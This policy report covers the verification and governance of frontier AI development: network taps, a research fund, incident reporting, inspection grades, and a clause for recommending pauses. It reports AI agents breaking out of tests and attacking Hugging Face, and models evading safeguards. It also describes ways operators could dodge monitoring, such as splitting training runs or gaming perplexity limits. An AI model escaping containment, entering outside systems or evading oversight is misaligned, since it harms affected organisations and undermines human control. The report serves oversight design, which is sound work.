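Software can combine power readings with other measurements to infer what a cluster is doing. In one set of tests, such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If it were equally accurate on all other work, it would still wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. An operator could also split a training run into smaller jobs. BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, which its developers could in theory have presented as 58 separate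 jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each.

Another approach is to make a cluster physically unsuitable for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly while severely restricting each group's connection to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Progress in distributed training threatens this approach. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one project synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. A fund could pay one team to build the restriction and another to try to train a model despite it.

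### Confirming a training run without exposing its secrets

Developers will not hand a rival their models, data or code. Harack and colleagues describe a way to check a training run without doing so, using a data centre that both sides build and guard together:

1. During training, devices called network taps copy the data passing between the chips. They reduce each piece to a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, and send only the code to the verifier.
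2. The verifier later picks parts of the run to check. The developer loads the original data for those parts into the shared data centre.
3. The shared data centre recalculates the codes. If they match, the developer has supplied the same data that the taps recorded.
4. The shared data centre repeats the calculations or runs agreed tests, and releases only the result.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds precautions such as repeating the calculations on several kinds of machine and wiping their memory. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might produce such devices in as little as several months. Ansari cites an estimate that new features inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would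 take another four years before enough chips had them.

Confidential computing already offers a partial alternative. A chip can prove that it is genuine and show which code is running in a sealed part of its memory, according to a speaker in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. But in April 2026, Ansari reported that existing versions did not work across many chips at once, as a frontier training run would require. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also warns that some states' spies may be able to break into the sealed memory.

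Small pilots are under way. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which uses network taps and repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs another test site where a government-funded "red team" tries to defeat the verification devices and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, and success on one rack is weak evidence that the methods would work on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

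These systems also do not detect hidden data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) puts undeclared computing outside its scope, as does *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, whose author expects the solution to be more political than technical. Experts disagree even about whether the hardware can be built. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates of what it would take to develop hardware that rival states could rely on, and they ranged from tens of millions of dollars and two years to "total impossibility". A fund should therefore pay for competing prototypes and attacks on them before anyone pays to install a device worldwide.

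### Protecting whistleblowers

An employee can report things that no device measures, such as a hidden data centre or an order to falsify a test. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they are fairly simple and have precedents. They are less sure how well the programmes would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

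A whistleblower may need protection from a government as well as an employer. American law cannot protect an engineer in a Chinese state laboratory, and an American on a classified project may risk prison. Baker and colleagues suggest programmes with a narrow scope and private reporting, so that staff can report a violation without publishing trade or military secrets. A fund could pay for secure channels, legal help and relocation. It could also pay for research into recognising false reports planted by a rival.

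National parliaments may provide some of the legal protection. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the American elections of November 2026, Wiblin saw signs that whistleblower protection for AI staff might have enough votes in Congress to override a presidential veto.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support international work on such tools, both technical and political, to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. They said they were asking early because AI may soon automate AI research and no company or country wants to slow down alone.

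The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison later counted 1,324. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among them Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. An early tally in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, together about 4% of the three companies' staff. The senior names are impressive, but the list isn't a survey of what AI workers think.

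People who disagreed about slowing down could still agree to build verification tools. One OpenAI signatory wrote that he did not favour stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

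The wording helped too. "Pace" is milder than "pause", and the letter mentions "emerging risks" without saying what they are. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that a reader would think of models breaking out of tests, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is good evidence that a research fund would have support inside the companies, but it does little to show that the companies would let anyone use the results to stop them.

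### Designing the fund

The UK's Alignment Project shows that governments and rival companies will pay into one research programme. It supports research on keeping AI systems reliable and controllable, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes its offer as grants, computing power and mentoring. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers, along with the Canadian and Australian institutes. But companies need controllable products anyway, so they have more reason to fund this research than to fund verification devices that governments might later use to restrict them.

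For that reason, states should provide most of the money for a verification fund. On an annual budget of $60 million, they might pay $45 million and companies $15 million. States could divide their part using the UN's scale for its regular budget, a scale based mainly on national income. At the 2025 to 2027 rates, the United States would pay 22%, or $9.9 million, and China about 20%, or $9 million. If the United States stayed out, the other members' payments would rise by 28%, and China's would reach about $11.5 million. Without a treaty, payments would probably be voluntary, so members should pledge them for several years at a time.

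The founding text could limit each company to 5% of the budget, or $3 million. Five companies could then provide the whole industry share, but none could threaten the fund by leaving. OpenAI's $7.5 million commitment to the Alignment Project would exceed the limit.

Independent scientists should select the projects through open competitions. Company engineers should advise the fund, because they know which ideas would work in a real data centre, but they should not vote on grants. The reviewers of a device meant for use between the United States and China should include scientists from both countries. Neither government should have a veto over individual grants, since it could block a tool for being too effective.

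Inventors could keep their patents if they gave every member a free licence to use the results for verification. Otherwise one country might have to buy its monitoring devices from a rival's company, on the rival's terms. Publishing the designs would let each side look for hidden weaknesses. A suitable clause would be: "Grant recipients shall publish all designs and test results, but may withhold details of an unrepaired flaw for up to 180 days."

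Most of the research requires no company secrets. Teams can test network taps on openly available models and public data. They would need real commercial workloads only in late trials, and the developer could then keep its data at its own site or at a jointly guarded one.

### How rivals can test the same device

A device that satisfies American engineers is useless in an agreement with China if Chinese engineers think it contains a hidden transmitter. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers made the case for mutually trusted research in Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, while acknowledging that acceptable arrangements would need further testing and contact with governments. A joint test could work like this:

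1. Engineers from both countries agree on a design and publish it.
2. A factory makes the devices while observers from both countries watch. Harack and colleagues point out that taps and sensors do not need the latest chip technology, so an older and less secret factory would do.
3. Each side picks devices at random and takes them apart.
4. Both sides install the remaining devices in a test cluster and try to fool them.
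5. The fund publishes both sides' findings together, including any disagreements.

The random selection limits how many devices anyone can tamper with undetected. If 5% of a large batch were altered, the chance that 60 randomly chosen devices would all be clean is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or just under 5%. Each side would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered device, though its engineers would still have to recognise the alteration. Sampling does not help if the flaw is in the shared design, because every device would match.

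American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so the test cluster might have to be in a third country. The United States and the Soviet Union overcame greater difficulties in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare methods of estimating its size.

### An illustrative annual budget

The Alignment Project's first round averaged £450,000 a project, or about $600,000. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) is a guide to funding larger teams. The British research agency offered £100,000 to £3 million for projects of up to 18 months on secure AI agents. The budget below uses these figures for grants and prototypes, and its other amounts are assumptions.

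| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 30 at $600,000 | $18 million |
| Competing prototypes | 4 teams at $4 million | $16 million |
| Test clusters | 2 at $5 million | $10 million |
| Red teams | 3 at $2 million | $6 million |
| Secretariat | 25 staff at $200,000 | $5 million |
| Security and legal work | | $3 million |
| Whistleblower channels and research | | $2 million |
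| Total | | $60 million |

This is a large sum for a new AI institution. Britain gave the body that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Existing verification bodies cost more. The organisation that runs the nuclear test ban's sensors spends roughly $130 million a year, and the chemical weapons inspectorate about €80 million. The IAEA's regular budget exceeds €400 million, more than a third of it for nuclear verification. All three operate working systems, whereas the fund would only develop one. Installing devices in every large data centre would need a separate and probably much larger budget.

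A smaller fund could start with $15 million a year, enough for ten grants, one prototype, a rented test cluster and a small staff. It should still pay for a red team, because otherwise it could not tell a secure device from one that nobody had seriously tried to break.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists worked on verifying a nuclear test ban for nearly two decades before governments negotiated the treaty. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. Its task was to work out how states could share seismic recordings to detect underground nuclear explosions. The group could not negotiate a ban or decide whether its system would be good enough to verify one.

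The group ran three worldwide trials. In 1984, dozens of countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the times at which seismic waves reached their stations. In 1991, stations also sent full recordings to experimental data centres in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra. Coordinating four centres was cumbersome, so the scientists redesigned the system around one. The third trial, which tested the new design, began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty.

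The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, with a monitoring network that drew heavily on the group's work. Diplomats could point to existing stations and to data that countries had already exchanged. The network later recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

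The research made an agreement easier to write but did not make governments willing to reach one. In 1982 the United States declined to resume earlier test ban talks, and negotiations on the final treaty began only in 1994, after the Cold War. The scientists kept working in between, so they kept their expertise and their contacts with each other. Governments carried out hundreds of nuclear tests in those years.

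Verifying AI is harder partly because the details of a training run stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them. A country could detect another's explosion from its own territory because seismic waves cross borders. AI researchers also cannot count on having 18 years, because chip designs and training methods change within months.

### Paying for research to postpone limits

A government could use the fund in the same way, to look responsible while its companies continue as before. Each year it could announce a generous contribution and say that verification was not ready yet. Delay could also make the tools less useful. Ansari warns that chip registries and built-in controls depend on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips, and that this may not last. By the estimates above, new features inside chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and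 spread.

But refusing to create a fund would not bring limits any sooner. A government that wants to delay can already say that verification is impossible, and successful trials would make that excuse harder to use. Harack and colleagues note that new ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control near the end of the Cold War and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

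The founding text can also make it harder to postpone decisions. Members should agree on a passing standard before each trial, since a reluctant government could otherwise demand more certainty every time a device succeeded. They could add a deadline: "The Parties shall vote on the use of a device within six months of its meeting the agreed standard." Measures that need little research should not wait for the fund. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace technology that does not yet exist, and whistleblower programmes could begin immediately. If members increase the budget every year but keep cancelling field trials, they are probably using research as a substitute for commitments.

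A fund can also produce good tools that only one side trusts. Early signs would be that one country's scientists stop attending tests, its red team cannot examine the full design, or it starts a separate programme. The fund would have to repeat the work with engineers whom that country accepts, even if they were slower or more expensive, because more grants to the same laboratories would not solve the problem.

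Capture by contributors may be harder to notice. AI companies could steer the money towards checking claims they want to prove, such as that a customer is using the approved model, and away from claims they would rather leave unchecked, such as those about how much of their computing goes into AI research. The fund could publish how much it spends on each of Baker and colleagues' four tasks. Members would then see if almost nothing was going to finding undeclared work, which is the violation a cheating developer would be most likely to commit.

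## Monitoring, incident reporting and inspection

Verification, even with perfect devices, requires a claim to check and permission to check it. An agreement therefore has to settle what companies report to the international body, how quickly they report it, and whether inspectors may visit to confirm that it is true. The reports can be routine ones about a developer's normal work, such as its training runs, or incident reports about something that went wrong.

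Routine reports could cover how far AI systems are taking over AI research. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, considers this the capability most likely to make frontier development outpace the rules. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that developers report on it confidentially to the US government every quarter, and report any material change within four business days. An international body could ask for the same reports. In the table, the deadlines for automated research are ARI's and the rest are illustrative.

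| Information | Who reports it | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs, chips and sites | Developer | Every three months | National authority and international body |
| AI research done by AI systems, and human oversight of it | Developer | Every three months, or four business days after a material change | National authority and international body |
| A model crossing a capability threshold | Developer or national safety institute | 72 hours | All member governments |
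| A serious incident | Developer and any victim that notices | 72 hours | All member governments, then the public |

### Three grades of access

If an AI agent breaks out of a test and gets into another company's server, the best evidence is the developer's log of what the agent did. Who sees the log depends on whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory, and on whether inspectors can visit the developer to examine it.

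The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. As National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes it, the developer's own controls should catch the escape, an internal team and an outside auditor check whether those controls work, and a committee of the board reads their reports. The log can stop with that committee. No government agency supervises the process, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies need not publish the audits. Governments also cannot rely on victims to report attacks, because some of the organisations that AI models attacked in 2026 never noticed.

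The accord's wording is also weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The committee's own agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, so its lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should".

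California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to Tam in *United States*. California gives developers 15 days to report to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, while New York will allow 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The federal bills have not yet passed. An international agreement would have to require states to pass reports to a federal authority, and that authority to pass them to the international body.

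Inspection lets the body's staff visit the developer's site, read the log itself, compare it with records from the network equipment, interview the engineers and run the model again. The developer and its government no longer choose which facts to pass on, though they can still obstruct the visit.

| Grade | Where someone can withhold the log | Where delay arises | Where it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
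| Voluntary reports | The developer tells nobody, or its government does not pass on the report | The developer waits for its lawyers or a product launch | Few people hold copies, so the risk is low |
| Mandatory reports | The developer decides that the event was not serious, or the national authority classifies the report | Each office uses its full deadline | The national authority's and the body's databases |
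| Inspection | The developer deletes the log, or the state refuses entry | Disputes over visas, notice and which rooms to open | Inspectors who work for a rival's intelligence service |

Requiring complete logs to be kept for a year would make deleting them a violation in itself. If the national authority also had to forward every report unchanged, it could not remove embarrassing details.

An informal channel can be fast and still work badly. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes what led to the American order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. About a day later, the Commerce Department restricted the models in a letter that Anthropic says gave no details of the security concern. It is unclear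 whether anyone independent had tested Amazon's claim. A formal procedure would have recorded the claim, arranged for someone to repeat the test, and given Anthropic a chance to respond.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyberattacks. Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) counted 406 names on the published list, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI. The scientists came from 34 countries, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. University of Toronto professor David Lie says in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the drafters talked to people in both AI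 and computer security.

The body would set standards for containment, or limits on what a model can reach and do. Developers would at first keep these models on computers with no connection to outside networks. Because a disconnected model cannot do many useful jobs, the scientists also want standard practices for allowing connections safely. They ask developers to adopt strict containment immediately, before governments agree on formal oversight.

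The body would also keep a registry of containment failures. Developers would have to report every failure, and the reports would eventually become public. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who signed the letter, compared this to the investigation of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations.

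The letter has no legal force, and it asks that the body be developed in consultation with governments and experts. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of an existential threat to humanity. The signatories partly agree about the cause. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A registry would be useful on either view, since engineers also learn from ordinary mistakes.

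To compare developers, the registry would need to record how many tests each one runs. If one company reports 12 escapes in 100,000 test runs and another reports two in 1,000, the second has fewer escapes but a rate about 17 times higher. Without the number of runs, the more careful company would look worse.

### Writing the reporting duty

Existing laws define a serious incident mainly by the harm it causes. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the European definition suits finished AI systems better than frontier models, so an incident without physical damage might not count. To fill the gap, European Commission guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which clearly covers a thief breaking into a developer's servers but less clearly covers a developer's model breaking into someone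 else's. California's definition also depends largely on death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face might fall outside it. An international agreement should not copy the AI Act's definition, although the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

It should also cover the period before release. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, written with Costa Rica's technology minister, asks for monitoring and reporting of incidents "after deployment". That would leave out break-ins like those of mid-2026. A wider definition could read:

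A serious incident is an event during the training, testing, internal use or public use of a frontier model in which (a) the model enters a computer system without authorisation; (b) anyone, including the model, copies its weights without authorisation; (c) the model evades a safeguard meant to prevent (a) or (b); or (d) the model contributes to a death, a serious injury or a serious disruption of essential services.

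Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Clause (c) covers near misses. Developers deliberately provoke their models in tests, so the text should exempt any evasion that a test was designed to produce, as long as the model stays inside the test environment.

The date a report is due depends on when the reporting period starts. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If a developer had 72 hours from discovery to tell its national authority, and the authority had another 48 hours to tell the international body, the body would have received OpenAI's report by 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended. If Hugging Face had also been required to report, the body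 would have known about the attack by 21 July at the latest. It could then have required every developer to search its logs.

A first report has to be short if it is to arrive quickly. It could give the time, the model, the systems affected and whether the attack has stopped, with a full account due after 30 days. The body could publish a summary after 90 days. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises an essay in which Amodei proposes that companies disclose serious incidents publicly and share the most sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators. The mandate could make a similar distinction: "The Body may withhold technical details from publication, but not the fact that an incident occurred."

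Reports also need independent checks. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development and deployment can be constrained in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". A drafter could apply all three to the scientists' rule about keeping models off outside networks. The developer would report each test of a cyber-capable model, network records would verify that the test computers were disconnected, and an outside auditor would look for tests the developer had not reported.

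Punishing companies for what they report would encourage them to hide incidents. In the United States, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI agreement could protect prompt and honest reports in the same way, while requiring countries to penalise concealment.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

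The IAEA's safeguards system combines mandatory reports with inspection. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material to the agency and set up a national office to account for it. If a power station ships fuel on 3 March, the operator records the shipment and the national office must report it by 30 April, 30 days after the end of the month. If the state thinks material may be missing, it must send a special report without delay.

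In routine inspections, IAEA staff compare a facility's records with the nuclear material on site. They count fuel assemblies, measure samples, and check the seals and cameras they installed earlier. The agency bases its detection goals on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, of spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. An AI body could similarly visit a site every month if developers there were automating AI research, and once a year if the site only ran approved models for customers.

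These inspections concentrated on declared material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings at a site they had been visiting for years. In response, the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol also reports activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit other places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building at a site they are already inspecting. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but doing so is voluntary. Iran applied it for a few years, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021.

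When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's Director General, who informs its 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can refer the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. This process was slow in Iran's case. An opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site in August 2002, but the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. It reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

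The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three of them, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined it. North Korea did, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board referred the case to the UN Security Council in 1993, but governments failed to stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

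The IAEA precedent is least suited to the United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI. As recognised nuclear powers, they let the agency inspect only civilian sites that they choose to offer. Both also have a veto in the Security Council, so a referral would achieve nothing against either of them. Negotiators would need another response to violations, such as a right for the other side to suspend its own obligations.

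Cost is less of an obstacle. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, including roughly 300 inspectors who make about 3,000 visits a year. It spends around €160 million of its regular budget on verification, or about €53,000 per visit, including laboratories, cameras and analysts. At that rate, monthly visits to 40 large data centres would cost about €25 million a year. AI inspectors would probably cost more, because the companies they inspect could offer them much higher salaries.

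### National institutes or international inspectors

National safety institutes already have some of the access that international inspectors would need, partly because their staff can hold security clearances. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes building on this by making the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main federal institution for frontier safety. Belfield would have national institutes form a network well before his proposed agency tried any inspections.

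Other governments may not believe what a national institute tells them. An executive order of June 2026 provides for American officials to examine models for up to 30 days before release, but *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. A Chinese official who heard that a model had passed would not know what the examination involved. A foreign institute can also lose its access to models. The Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October.

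Where evaluators work also affects how much they see. The proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as the Pentagon places its staff in weapons factories. They could watch companies make decisions. But examiners who depend on the industry for money or future jobs may be reluctant to criticise it. Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to Amodei, says that his proposals would hand this work to a network of people his company helped to fund. To reduce the risk of bias, an agreement can have the international body or a government choose and pay the examiners, and bar them from working for the company for some years afterwards.

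As a compromise, Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since the early 1990s, and the IAEA inspects both countries as well. American and Chinese institutes could exchange inspectors in the same way, with a few staff from the international body present to report to everyone else. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* would limit the most intrusive checks to the most capable systems and require cross-border incident reports more widely.

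Countries without frontier laboratories could instead get information by setting conditions for access to their markets. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, admit AI products only after safety tests and independent audits. The countries could also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. This might work even if the US government refused to forward reports, but it would reveal little about models that companies use only internally.

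### Evidence for a decision on a pause

Voluntary reports can show that a danger exists. If a developer admits that its model copied itself to an outside server, governments have good reason to meet and to ask other developers whether the same has happened to them. But a company that reports no such incidents may have had none, or may have decided not to mention them. A council that relied on these reports would learn mostly about the most candid companies, and might recommend a pause for the wrong ones.

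Mandatory reports would let a council compare companies and follow trends. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes setting thresholds at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. Regular reports could show that a company was approaching a threshold, though they would not reveal that a company was lying. They might justify a recommendation aimed at one company or one kind of research.

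Inspectors could confirm the cause of an incident and check whether the developer had fixed it. They could also check that rivals had stopped once a pause began, although they could miss hidden data centres. If models were improving quickly, a council might have to act on reports before inspectors had finished.

### The objection from secrecy

Companies and governments have good reasons to fear disclosure. A full account of a break-in could teach criminals how to repeat it. Details of a training run could help a competitor, and a report about a military model could reveal what an army can do. Inspectors can also spy on the places they inspect. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

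Incident reports can avoid most of this. The time of an escape, the safeguard that failed and the resulting harm reveal little about how a developer trained its model. De Mooy points out that the American government has for decades published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. An AI body could publish what developers must report and keep its tests secret. States could give the body only a bare notice about a military model, but they would then have to trust each other about the rest.

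Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing the weights of American models, which would give it more extensive access to them than the US government has. If so, secrecy is keeping information from the public and regulators more than from China. But this is a suspicion, and it is also a reason to improve security before creating another database for spies to attack. The body should collect only the information it needs, and never the weights.

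The objection is stronger against inspection, because an inspector who examines a model's training may learn how to copy it. The IAEA's Additional Protocol addresses a similar problem with "managed access", which lets a state cover equipment or restrict inspectors' movements to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. A jointly guarded data centre that releases only test results would give AI developers similar protection. Some military sites would probably stay closed under any agreement the United States and China would sign, and each country would have to decide whether it could accept a pause that the other might be breaking at those sites.

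## Drafting the power to recommend a pause

A council that considers a pause will have to decide on incomplete evidence, while the developers involved lose money and their rivals keep working. Governments are unlikely to agree on a procedure at that moment, so the instrument should already contain one. An illustrative clause:

1. The Director shall open a review within 24 hours of learning of an event listed in Annex B.
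2. An independent panel shall report within 14 days whether the event is an extreme case.
3. If the panel finds an extreme case, the Council shall meet within 72 hours.
4. The Council may recommend a pause by a two-thirds majority.
5. The recommendation shall name the developers concerned and the states that host them.
6. It shall list the activities to pause and those that may continue.
7. It shall lapse after 90 days unless the Council renews it.
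8. The Council shall end it earlier if the panel finds that the developers have met the stated conditions.
9. Each developer and state named shall announce within seven days whether it will comply, and give reasons.

If everyone used the full time allowed, the Council would meet 18 days after the Director learned of the event.

### Defining an extreme case

Without a definition of "extreme", governments would argue about the word in the middle of an emergency. A drafter could write:

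"An extreme case is one in which credible evidence indicates a serious risk that specified frontier development will lead to (a) mass deaths or the collapse of essential services; (b) an AI system that its developer cannot reliably stop; or (c) a model able to develop a system that would cause the harms in (a) or fit the description in (b); and in which no less restrictive measure would remove the risk in time."

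Part (c) follows *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help build a model that could, or do either after modification. A model that is only very good at AI research may look harmless until its successors exist.

A California state agency proposed a narrower test in November 2026. Officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the developer could challenge them in court. The proposal still needs the legislature's approval. The word "imminent" suits a model already in use, but it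 would exclude many dangers that appear during training, when the harm may be months away. Requiring "compelling" rather than "credible" evidence better protects developers against mistakes. But a council that can only recommend a pause has less need of such a high standard than California's officials, who would be giving orders.

The definition should also list the harms it covers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that governments may weigh mass unemployment differently from the danger of rogue AI. The wording above omits mass unemployment because a country can respond to it with its own laws.

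The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the definition would work. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the UN's scientific panel treated the attack as an unusually clear sign of how people might lose control of AI. It would have justified a review, but it would not have been an extreme case if OpenAI could have removed the danger by disconnecting its test computers.

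### A capability threshold as the trigger

A trigger requires the body to examine a case but leaves its findings open. The most familiar candidate is a capability threshold. The body can estimate a model's capability from training compute or measure it with tests.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a limit based on compute. They propose a "pause button", a system of controls on chips that would stop training runs above that limit. A body can count compute before a model is finished, while tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers that nobody thought to test for. The figures they cite include 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster of that speed could in theory finish the run in about 28 hours, so developers would have to report a run before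 they started it.

OpenAI passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with GPT-4 in 2023, so by 2026 this limit would flag any frontier model. The limit would also need regular revision, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust it whenever a new model matches the previous best on a broad set of tests with less compute. If a model needed a quarter as much, for example, the panel could cut the limit to a quarter.

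OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. Developers would agree not to cross limits based partly on perplexity until researchers could monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, but the score depends on the text used and on how the model divides it into pieces. The body would therefore have to choose the text, keep it secret and convert the scores to a common scale.

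A developer can get around a compute limit by splitting one large training run into several that each stay below it. If the limit is based on perplexity instead, the developer could stop the initial training just short of it and then add dangerous skills through further training, which may barely change the model's perplexity. A drafter can cover both loopholes by writing "the total compute used to produce a model, including later training and any earlier model on which it is based", and by requiring new tests after each major change.

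### A serious incident as the trigger

Incidents are easier for governments to understand than test scores. An agreement would need a duty to report incidents anyway, so the body could use those reports, but it would have to filter them. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. If every incident triggered a review, the body would open about one a day. A narrower trigger would be "an incident in which a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system and the developer fails to stop it within 24 hours".

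Developers could conceal an incident or describe it as an ordinary technical fault. That description may also be sincere. Yann LeCun, for example, attributed the mid-2026 incidents mainly to engineering failures. The trigger should therefore depend on what the model did, and the panel should determine the cause. Finke warns that someone who wanted to prolong restrictions could stage incidents, and a rival could do the same to start a pause. Investigators would need the original logs to tell a staged escape from a real one.

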